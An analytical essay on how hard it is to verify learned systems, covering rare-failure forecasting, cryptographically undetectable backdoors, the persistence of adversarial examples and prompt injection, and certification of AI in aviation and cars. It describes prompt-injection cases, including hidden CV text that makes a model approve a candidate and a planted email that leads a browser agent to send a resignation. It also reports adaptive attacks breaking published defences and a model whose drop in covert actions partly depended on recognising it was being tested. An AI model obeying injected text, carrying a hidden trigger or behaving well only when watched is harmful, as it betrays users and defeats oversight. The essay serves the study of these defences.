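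Language models allow better extrapolation because they assign a probability to every possible answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues used these probabilities to measure how close each request came to producing a harmful result. A program can calculate the probability of a particular harmful text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive fragments, so it can detect a one-in-a-billion chance without running the model a billion times.

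The team found that the highest probability among n requests, Q(n), grows in a regular way:

−ln(−ln Q(n)) ≈ a ln n + b

They estimated a and b from the riskiest requests in a small sample, then extended the line to larger numbers of requests. In the following invented example, −ln Q halves each time the number of requests grows tenfold:

| Requests | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
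| 100 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 150 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 12 |

A tester who tried 1,000 requests once each would probably see no harmful answer. But if the pattern in the first two rows holds, 100,000 requests would include one with a substantial chance of producing a harmful answer.

The forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many requests as the sample. For requests about dangerous chemicals, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. That is crude, but a developer could use it to judge whether to expect a failure in the first week of use or only after years. The method assumes that future requests come from the same source as the sample and that the line stays straight beyond it. An attacker's requests come from a different source, and if a model behaves well only in tests, the forecast risk would be too low.

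Wu and Hilton studied a related problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using small transformers and a precisely defined distribution of inputs. Their most successful approach searches for inputs that make the rare output likely, then corrects for how unusual those inputs are. Another approach fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates from it, and both gave better estimates than plain sampling. But real users' inputs do not follow a precisely defined distribution, and neither approach can reliably find a failure that depends on a secret trigger.

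### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that such triggers can be impossible to find in practice. In their scenario, a company pays someone else to train a classifier. The dishonest trainer delivers a network that works well, but keeps a key for changing the network's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

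The first method uses digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is genuine. Anyone can check a signature with a public key, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The trainer adds a component to the network that reads a message and a signature from tiny details of the input, such as the last digit of each brightness value. The component overrides the network's normal answer only if the signature is valid.

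To find an input on which the altered and original networks disagree, a tester would have to forge a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient test can do this, however the tester chooses the inputs. With a typical modern scheme, forgery would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts. But someone who examined the network's weights might notice the component that checks signatures, so this backdoor is reliably hidden only from people who can't examine them.

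The second method also hides the backdoor from people who can inspect the network. Some simple networks start with a layer of random weights that training never changes, and the dishonest trainer draws these weights from a subtly different distribution. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. For one type of network, the problem is solving noisy linear equations, and for a type with a single hidden layer of ReLU nodes, it is detecting a faint pattern in random data. Even someone with all the weights and the training data therefore could not efficiently tell whether the network has a backdoor.

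The theorem also limits what can be proved about a network. Suppose an honestly trained network of this type is locally robust, while its backdoored twin has an adversarial example near every input. A sound verifier never certifies the twin, so if it could efficiently certify the honest network, it could be used to tell the two apart. The theorem rules that out, so no sound and efficient verifier can certify even the honest network. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem because it certifies a vote over noisy copies of an input instead of the network itself.

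The result depends on unproved assumptions, though much of internet security depends on similar ones. It also requires a dishonest trainer, so it is not evidence that ordinary training creates such hidden triggers by accident. The second method covers only simple networks, not language models. A buyer who can't rule out dishonesty needs evidence about how the trainer produced the network, which tests of the finished network cannot supply.

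### When the test is wrong

A test also needs a way to decide whether the system passed, which software engineers call an oracle. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini observe that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and that much of the remaining doubt concerns the oracle and the equipment that runs the tests.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how large this problem can be. The benchmark contains 500 real programming problems and marks each solution by running tests on it. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. A model could therefore repair the code properly and still fail on about one in six problems in the whole benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training,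 which inflates their scores. This may not cancel out the effect of the faulty tests, which lower scores.

An imperfect oracle also changes the rule of three. If it overlooks half of all failures, a clean run of n trials limits the failure rate to 6/n instead of 3/n. If it wrongly reports a failure in 1% of trials and the real failure rate is far lower, most reported failures will be false alarms, and people will have to check each one to find the real failures. A second program can often supply the right answer for a tax program, but the oracle for a chatbot's medical advice may be a panel of doctors who disagree, or another language model with flaws of its own.

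### What prior evidence can add

The rule of three uses only a system's test results. Engineers usually also know a good deal about the system's design, its makers and similar products, so it seems unreasonable to judge a carefully built aircraft computer by its test results alone.

Littlewood and Strigini took this reply seriously and worked out how much it helps. They used Bayesian statistics, which combine a prior belief with new evidence. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

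((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

where a and b describe the prior belief. For someone with no prior knowledge, a is 1 and b is 0. After 1,000 hours without a failure, this person should expect an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours, and a 95% chance of surviving only the next 53.

If a stays at 1, the system has an even chance of surviving for b + t₀ hours, the sum of the prior belief and the testing time. To reach a million hours after testing for 1,000, an engineer would have to start with a prior belief worth 999,000 hours. The test would contribute a thousandth of the total, and the rest would depend on whether the prior belief was justified.

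A good track record justifies less confidence than people tend to assume. If all n systems built with a method have met the required standard, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh system still has a one in 12 chance of falling short. This estimate also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software. Developers of language models face the same difficulty when a new model is much more capable than the last.

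Building several versions of a system and letting them vote helps less than it would if they failed independently. In experiments with conventional software, versions written by different teams tended to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Neural networks have a similar weakness, since an adversarial example made for one often causes errors in another.

Proof is the best source of strong prior belief. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said that it could not yet do so for any. The seL4 kernel and the verified parts of CompCert are good reasons to think that it now can for some. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini argued that proof and careful design are evidence that a program is perfect, rather than that it fails at a particular low rate. This can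 make a demanding requirement much easier to meet. By their earlier figures, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure somewhere in the fleet over 30 years. An engineer who is 90% sure that the software has no such fault can claim the same level of safety without 3 billion hours of tests.

That argument rarely works for a whole learned system, because the system is known to make mistakes. Nobody can be 90% sure that an image classifier is perfect when it mislabels 2% of its test images. The argument can work for a narrow property of a small network, such as the "clear of conflict" rule for the aircraft collision-avoidance network. Given a proof that the network obeys that rule, nobody needs to estimate how often it breaks the rule, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

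Prior knowledge also supports a stronger conclusion about Waymo than its miles do alone. If the same share of serious crashes is fatal for Waymo as for human drivers, its death rate should be about 95% lower too. This is plausible, since anything that prevents violent collisions should prevent deaths. But driverless cars may fail in ways that human drivers do not, and Kalra and Paddock give crashes caused by cyberattacks as an example. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but if Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars share a vulnerability, an attacker could exploit it in many of them on the same day, however many safe miles they had driven.

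## How long do flaws survive in learned systems?

A specific input that makes a model fail may stop doing so soon after someone reports it, and a model may leave service within months. The classes of flaw behind such failures last much longer. Researchers described adversarial examples in 2013, and they still defeat the best-defended classifiers on about a fifth of small test photographs. Prompt injection, in which text that a language model reads takes control of its behavior, dates from 2022. Both a leading developer and a British government agency doubt it will ever be fully solved. There is less evidence about repairs. A company that sells security tests reports that its customers fixed 38% of the serious flaws found in AI applications, about half the rate for ordinary programming interfaces.

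### What to count

The lifetime of a software vulnerability starts with the code change that introduced it. Training sets all of a learned system's weights together, so there is no equivalent change from which to date a flaw. How long a flaw lasts therefore depends on what counts as the flaw.

Suppose a shop's chatbot must not reveal other customers' orders, but does so whenever a request contains a certain sentence. That sentence is a failing input, and it works until the developer blocks it, perhaps the same afternoon. The model's tendency to reveal orders in response to such sentences is a flaw in the model. Other wordings will probably trigger it too, so the flaw remains until retraining removes it or the model goes out of service. If the next model reveals orders in response to similar requests, the class of flaw has lasted longer than the first model.

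OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and planned to remove it from ChatGPT in October. A flaw unique to GPT-5.5 would therefore last about six months in ChatGPT, even if nobody noticed it, whereas vulnerabilities in ordinary software have a half-life of 1,041 days. Models with downloadable weights may last much longer, since anyone can keep running an old copy.

Adversarial examples have persisted as a class for almost 13 years. Comparing this with the 4.1-year average for software would be unfair, because that average describes individual vulnerabilities. Classes of flaw persist in software too. For example, programmers forgot to check a limit in the OpenBSD code of 1998 and again in the code behind Heartbleed, and they still make this mistake. But adding the missing check normally removes that vulnerability permanently, whereas a repaired model usually still fails on other inputs close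 to the original one.

### Adversarial examples since 2013

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* raised the question of why a network that does well on new images fails on adversarial examples, which look exactly like those images. The paper suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that they hardly ever appear in a test set, yet lie close to virtually every image in it, much as rational numbers lie close to every point on a line. If so, ordinary tests will rarely find one, and no list of known examples will ever be complete.

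A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues found a quick way to produce adversarial examples and used them for training. This training also reduced the errors that a network for reading handwritten digits made on the ordinary test set. Adversarial training has since become the most widely studied defence.

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, tests each one with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack programs. In April 2026 the leading classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, labelled 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. When the attacks could change each brightness value by up to 8/255, it labelled 73.71% correctly. The attacks therefore turned a right answer into a wrong one for 20% of the images, whereas an undefended classifier loses nearly all its right answers. With 100 classes instead of 10, the attacks reduced the leading classifier's accuracy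 from 75.22% to 42.66%.

These percentages count the images on which the attacks failed, so a better attack could lower them. Proofs cover only about half as many CIFAR-10 images at this radius. The classifier in second place for CIFAR-10 first scored 75.28%, which would have put it in the lead. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, then lowered its score to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gave 75.28% and called this classifier the most robust.

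Progress seems to have slowed. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 classifier dates from 2024, and Bunzel found that all 98 defended classifiers in the ranking appeared between 2018 and 2024. Researchers may have moved on to language models rather than run out of ideas, but there is also evidence of a limit. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the top-ranked classifier, measured how robustness grows with network size and the amount of training data, and predicted that accuracy under attack would rise slowly and level off at about 90%.

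The team also showed people some of the altered images that had fooled their best classifier. From this small study they estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some of the images no longer match their labels. A tenth of the images may therefore be an unfair test at this radius. That would still leave about 16 percentage points of genuine mistakes by the classifier.

### The cost of the known defence

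Adversarial training also persists as only a partial remedy because it usually makes a classifier worse at its ordinary job. Papers on defences seldom show by how much, so Bunzel compared 186 defended classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design:

| Images and permitted change | Defended classifiers | Average accuracy, unaltered images | Average accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost on unaltered images |
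|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |

Only two classifiers did better than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. About half of the comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the loss for CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points, while the other losses stay the same or rise slightly. The table may understate the loss because the leading defended classifiers trained on up to 300 million extra synthetic images, which the ordinary ones generally did not have.

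An operator who expects few attacks has little reason to accept such losses. Bunzel argues that a loss of two points might be acceptable as insurance against attacks, while a loss of ten might make a classifier unusable. The flaw can survive in deployed systems even when the operator knows about a defence that would reduce it. PHP's developers faced a similar choice when a repair might have broken other people's extensions, but they eventually found a repair that worked.

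### Prompt injection since 2022

A language model may read web pages, emails or documents while it works for a user. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in that material and the model follows them. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. A recruiter uses a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so.

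He contrasts this with SQL injection, a flaw that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into one of its SQL commands, the visitor can type SQL and make the database run it. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare in websites. Parameterised queries prevent them by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database can never treat the text as a command.

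Language models have no equivalent remedy, because they receive instructions and documents as one sequence of text fragments and predict what comes next. Developers can mark which parts are documents, train the model to prioritize its instructions, or look for suspicious text. David C sees all three methods as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and documents on a technology that doesn't make one. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection was, and advises against using a language model where the remaining risk would be intolerable.

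Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI sells the Atlas browser, so it had a commercial reason to sound more optimistic. In 2026, prompt injection was still the most frequent finding, at 37.6%, in the security company Cobalt's tests of AI applications.

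Both statements are expert judgements about current models, not proofs. A future design might separate instructions from other text, but replacing one current model with another does not remove the weakness if both treat all text alike.

### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Designers had usually tested their defences against fixed collections of old attacks, or against general attack programs not adapted to the defence.

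The team chose and adapted an attack for each defence. Their programs generated an attack, tested it, and used the result to improve the next one. Over 500 people also tried to break some of the defences in an online contest. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because the models that usually score such tests can also be fooled.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
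|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective text found by automatic search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate detector to screen text | over 90% |
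| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to screen text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the team mostly kept each defence's original test. They also don't show how easy an attack is in practice, because the team allowed itself a lot of computing power and its program received the detectors' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not see. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors still stop unsophisticated attacks. On a selection of the tests, the contestants together broke every defence, while the automatic search succeeded 69% of the time. But hundreds of people took part, and a single success counted as breaking a defence, so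 a typical contestant may have done much worse.

The results show that we can underestimate how long a flaw lasts if we collect failing inputs, retest them on each new model and calculate their half-life. MetaSecAlign had reported that only 2% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of the adapted ones. Anyone who tracked only the fixed set would conclude that the flaw had almost disappeared.

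Estimates for image classifiers are more dependable, because existing attack programs find most of the failures with little computing. When researchers tried a newer attack on the leading CIFAR-100 classifier, its measured accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, or one image in 10,000. No attack program is that reliable against language models. Nasr and colleagues think researchers now test language-model defences less rigorously than they tested image-classifier defences a decade ago.

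### Repairing a model

A programmer fixes ordinary software by changing particular lines, and a colleague can read the change. The developer of a language model can add a filter or rewrite the instructions sent with every request, but changing the model itself requires further training.

OpenAI describes one such repair to Atlas, a browser in which a model can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a second model to attack the first by trial and error. The attacking model could test an attack in a simulator, see how the browser's model would reason and act, and revise the attack before using it. In one attack, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the browser's model found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the browser's model against the attacks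 it had found and released it to all Atlas users. It did not disclose how long this took or how often the attacks succeeded before and after, so outsiders cannot judge how well the repair worked.

Further training may also alter behaviour that nobody meant to change, since the model uses the same weights for many tasks. Adversarial training, for example, has measurably reduced image classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images. Developers can't tell from the new weights what else has changed, so they have to repeat their tests and compare the results.

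Such tests leave some doubt even about whether the repair stopped the attack that prompted it. If an attack email fails in all 300 trials against the new version, it could still succeed in up to 1% of attempts, by the rule of three. At that rate, someone who sent it 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer also has to check every ability the new version was supposed to keep, but can check only the ones somebody thought to test.

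### Does training remove a behaviour or hide it?

A model may pass these tests because training removed the unwanted behaviour, or because it made the behaviour harder to trigger. The results for Circuit Breakers suggest the second explanation. The defence is meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers, but adapted requests obtained them in every test case, so the model must still have been able to produce them. According to Nasr and colleagues, other researchers have also broken methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

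Schoen and colleagues' experiment on OpenAI's o3 model is consistent with this, since some of the fall in covert actions seemed to depend on the model recognising that it was being tested. A hidden flaw is worse than an unrepaired one for anyone measuring how long flaws last, because it will appear to have ended on the day of the training.

This evidence does not rule out removing a behaviour through training. Nasr and colleagues note that image classifiers have become more robust when the training program keeps searching for new attacks instead of using a fixed collection. That robustness extends only to the kinds of attack used in training. Researchers can define a kind of image attack precisely, for instance as all changes of up to 8/255, but nobody has an equally precise definition of every misleading email.

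### How many reported flaws do companies fix?

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. The Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* analyses more than 16,500 such tests, which Cobalt carried out at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of their findings in AI and language-model applications as high-risk, compared with 12% across all tests. The organisations had fixed 38% of the high-risk AI findings, up from 21% a year earlier but the lowest share for any type of test.

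On each of the following figures, companies fix a much smaller share of serious flaws in AI than in other software, though the size of the gap varies. In 2025, Cobalt reported that 69% of serious findings across all its tests were fixed. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) gives 77.3% for application programming interfaces (APIs), through which programs exchange data. The Cyentia Institute reports that a typical organisation fixes 86% of its high-risk findings, but this figure describes organisations and the 38% for AI describes findings, so the two may not be comparable.

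If companies fix 38.4% of high-risk AI flaws, 1.6 remain for each one fixed. Cobalt exaggerates the backlog when it claims that two remain.

The median time to fix a high-risk AI flaw rose from 19 days in 2025 to 36 in 2026. Cobalt sees this as progress, saying that companies that had fixed only the easy flaws were now tackling harder ones, some of which required retraining a model. That is plausible, since the share of flaws that were fixed also rose. But the median would also have risen if companies had become slower at fixing the same kinds of flaw.

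The median also leaves out every flaw that is still open. If it covers the same findings as the 38.4%, companies fixed only about 19% of all high-risk AI flaws within 36 days. Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) recommends the half-life instead, which is the time taken to fix half of all findings, including those still open. For high-risk findings of every type, the half-life is 10 days at the best organisations and 249 days at the slowest tenth. The published summaries give no half-life for AI findings, but 62% of them were still open, so companies had not yet fixed half.

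These periods start only when a tester reports a flaw, so the 36 days can't be compared with the average code lifetime of 4.1 years. The AI figures also mix flaws in models with flaws in the software around them. For example, testers often find that an application passes a model's output to another program without checking it, which a programmer can fix like any other software bug.

SecurityBrief UK reports that Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's chief technology officer, attributes most of the low repair rate to weaknesses inside the language models, which customers often cannot fix themselves. If he is right, many of these flaws will remain until a few model developers fix them. Ollmann recommends continuous penetration testing, which Cobalt sells. The Cyentia Institute did the analysis, but all the data come from Cobalt's customers, who may take more care over security than other companies. The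 figures are therefore better evidence of a difference in repair rates between types of software than of how many AI flaws companies fix in general.

### One update for every user

Developers of hosted models have a great advantage over most software makers because they can deliver a repair to users with almost no delay. When OpenAI replaced the model in Atlas, users did not have to install the new one themselves. Owners of old PHP installations and discontinued devices, by contrast, often have no official repair to install.

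A filter can be quicker still, because it needs no retraining. Once developers know the wording of an attack, they may be able to block it within hours. OpenAI also says it can test its systems with techniques seen in real attacks and use the results to improve its defences. A class of flaw might then last for years while most users are exposed to any particular attack only briefly.

The length of that exposure depends on how much the attacker has to change. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since there are endless ways to reword an attack. Detectors that look for more than exact phrases also failed against most of the adapted attacks. A quick filter therefore helps against people who copy a published attack, but much less against someone willing to keep trying. Central updates can also spread a new flaw in a retrained model to everyone at once.

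Developers can try to find attacks before anyone else does. OpenAI lets its attacking model see the browser model's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI reports that the attacking model found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports, but it does not report how many of the outsiders' strategies the model also found. That overlap would allow a rough estimate of how many strategies remain undiscovered, as it did for flaws in Forescout's network software.

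## Does deployment run ahead of verification?

Deployment of language models runs well ahead of verification. The same was true of driverless taxis for years, but there is now enough evidence to judge their safety on injuries, though not on deaths. Aviation regulators require evidence before approval, which has prevented a similar gap in the cockpit, but few if any learned functions have been approved for use there. Legal duties are taking effect slowly, and the European Union has postponed its main ones until December 2027 and later.

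### Defining the lag

Deployment runs ahead of verification if people use a system for some purpose before anyone can show that it meets its specification, by the standard of evidence normally required for that purpose.

That standard rarely requires proof. Most learned systems in use lack formal guarantees, as Ladner and colleagues point out. Nearly all other software lacks them too, so their absence cannot show whether learned systems are a special case. The definition therefore compares each system with what people ordinarily require for its job.

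The lag also depends on how the model is used. A chatbot that suggests recipes needs little verification. If a company lets the same model pay its invoices, the standard for payment systems applies, and the model may fall far short of it.

### What aviation asks for

Aircraft makers cannot put software into a certified aircraft until a regulator accepts the evidence for it. The amount of evidence depends on the software's design assurance level. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones and E for failures with no effect on safety. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers usually produce this evidence by writing down the requirements, connecting every function to one of them, and testing what the software does when equipment fails or a sensor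 delivers bad data.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why neural networks fit this scheme badly. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they have an interest in seeing such systems approved, but they acknowledge the obstacles. Nobody can trace a weight to a requirement. Structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have run, also stops being useful. For the list function in C, a test with an index of 2 runs one branch and a test with 7 runs the other, so a tester who tried only 2 would learn that part of the function had never run. In a network, every node takes part in every answer, so a single image gives 100% coverage without showing how the network handles any other image.

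The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a substitute called learning assurance. Suppose a company wants approval for a network that spots other aircraft in camera images. The company first states what the network must do and in which conditions, such as daylight and a minimum visibility. It collects images that represent those conditions and checks that they are complete and correctly labelled. It trains the network on the ground, freezes the weights, and measures performance on images not used in training. It must then show that the frozen network performs no worse on the aircraft's computers, which are less powerful than those used for training. Finally, it tests the network as part of the whole aircraft system.

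One of EASA's objectives asks for a measurable limit on how well the network's results carry over to new data. The simplest limit of this kind uses only the test set. If the network gets a share e of n independent test images wrong, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is below

e + √(3/(2n))

If a system errs on 2% of 10,000 test images, its true error rate is below about 3.2%. When errors are very rare, the rule of three gives a tighter limit. The formula assumes real flights supply the same mix of images as the test set, which is one reason so many of the objectives concern data.

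The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worries that the industry's draft standard, which takes a similar approach, puts too much weight on how a company develops a network and too little on the finished network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements based on six properties of the finished model and show that the model meets them. These properties include the model's expected error, how well the data cover the permitted inputs, and sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Sensitivity is close to local robustness, so verifiers could supply some of this evidence. The field is also exploring formal methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

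The FAA has a point, because a carefully designed learning process can still produce a bad network. But tests of the finished network cannot confirm very low failure rates, so regulators need evidence about the learning process as well as test results.

### A standard that stops at level C

The draft standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The joint committee writing it was formed in 2019. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the two bodies responsible, reports that the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and that publication was due in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

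The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will also go no higher than level C. According to the slides, this limit is meant to guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, in which the regulators take part, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

The ceiling happens to fall close to the point where testing stops being practical. For large aircraft, regulators use guide figures for how often each class of failure may occur. The rule of three converts them into test time:

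| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Acceptable rate per flight hour | Hours needed without a failure | Time with 100 units running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| C | major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| B | hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |
| A | catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

Regulators apply these rates to equipment, not to mistakes in software, so the table is only an illustration. For ordinary software at levels A and B, they rely on requirements, traceability and coverage instead of counting failures. Much of that evidence is unavailable for a neural network, and no realistic amount of testing can replace it.

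According to the slides, a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The slides also describe safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds, with some error accepted. These statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the network makes no more mistakes than its requirements allow. That meaning is reasonable, but weaker than the one people apply to a tax program.

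The first edition does not cover information security, so deliberate attacks with adversarial examples will need separate guidance. EUROCAE lists a report on security, which is also a draft due at the end of 2026. A study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, should follow in mid-2027.

### Which learned functions have regulators approved?

The clearest American case is a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins described the network, its intended operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a method for such evidence to satisfy the existing rules. The function is at level D, the lowest level with any effect on safety, and the pilot can ignore its recommendation.

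That agreement settles what evidence would count, but it isn't an approval of the function in a particular aircraft. Collins also chose an unusually easy case, because the old algorithm can presumably give testers the right answer for any input they want to check. Testers have no such reference for a network that detects aircraft in camera images.

PilotEye, a traffic detector of that sort, shows how long the wait can be. The Swiss company Daedalean developed it with the avionics maker Avidyne to warn small-aircraft pilots of other traffic. According to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*, Avidyne applied to the FAA for level C certification in December 2021, with EASA reviewing the application in parallel. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that approval was likely by early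 2025.

Later forecasts moved the date back. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of learned systems by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, thought a system that warns of runway overruns might come first, followed by traffic detection. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites EASA's AI programme manager, who thought a traffic detector might be certified early in 2026. When EASA (2026) described its work on AI to a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, it listed guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved product.

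Certified cockpits therefore have virtually no lag by the definition above. But if PilotEye works as intended, each year of delay also leaves flying less safe than it could be, because a traffic detector helps a lone pilot who might otherwise fail to see another aircraft. EASA accepts that some uses of AI bring safety benefits that conventional methods could not. Estimating how much safety is lost to the delay would require much the same evidence that the regulators are waiting for.

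### Outside the cockpit

Aviation companies are also trying out learned systems on the ground, for instance to predict when parts will need maintenance and to look for patterns in safety data. The approval system has more gaps there. EASA advises authorities to find out where AI is already used in safety-related work, including in their own offices, which suggests that some of them don't know. It proposes that a tool may need no approval of its own if someone independently checks all of its output, but should have to qualify to a level that matches the risk if people rely on the output without such checks.

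The rule is sensible but hard to keep following. An engineer who has seen a tool give 500 correct answers may check the next one less carefully, and the tool is then doing a job nobody has assessed it for. EASA warns that people may trust such systems too much, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough on its own.

Binding rules are still some way off. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, for systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond. A second proposal, which Unmanned Airspace had reported as due in 2026, will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA (2026) has also published draft guidance on advanced automation, in which the person responsible may be remote or absent.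 The guidance is exploratory and does not authorise anyone to install such a system.

### Driverless cars

ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers should derive safety requirements for the learned part from what the whole vehicle needs to be safe, manage the training data with those requirements in mind, argue from evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, and keep monitoring the system once it is on the road. The document is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard, and it has no legal force unless a regulator adopts it or a contract requires it.

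Regulators differ in how much evidence they require before a driverless car may carry people. In the European Union, an authority must approve a fully automated vehicle before sale. It examines the maker's documentation, audits how the maker manages safety, and runs its own tests. In the United States, makers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the states largely decide who may operate cars without a driver. Under rules that California introduced in 2018, a company that wanted to deploy driverless cars had to certify that it had tested them and was satisfied that they were safe, so permission rested largely on the company's judgement of its own evidence.

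The judgement that a system is safe enough to deploy can be wrong. In August 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, gained permission to run a paid driverless taxi service around the clock in San Francisco. In October one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, and dragged her as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later.

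Waymo's record is much better, but it too gathered most of its evidence after opening to the public, with its first public driverless rides in Phoenix in 2020. It has now driven enough miles to support a strong claim about serious injuries, but not yet one about deaths. If the standard is showing that the cars kill no more people than human drivers do, verification has lagged deployment by six years so far. Test cars alone could not have covered the necessary miles, so the lag isn't necessarily a failure of regulation. Waymo started in a small area and expanded as results came in, so relatively few people were exposed while the risk was least certain.

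### What precedes the release of a language model

No authority has to approve a language model before the public can use it. The developer tests the model, decides whether the results are acceptable, and usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests and their results. Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, may get early access if the developer invites them.

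OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly a learned system can be deployed. On 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in its own scheme for dangerous abilities. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had, and two days later OpenAI began giving selected customers access. The release came 27 days after the first warning, though internal testing had begun before the warning. By comparison, the makers of PilotEye, a device that only warns a pilot, had to expect a wait of more than three years.

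OpenAI restricted who could use Astra's dangerous abilities, and the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. The company did not claim that Astra lacked these abilities, so the safety of the release depends on the refusals and the access controls. Many published defences have failed against adaptive attacks, which gives outsiders little reason to trust the refusals without evidence.

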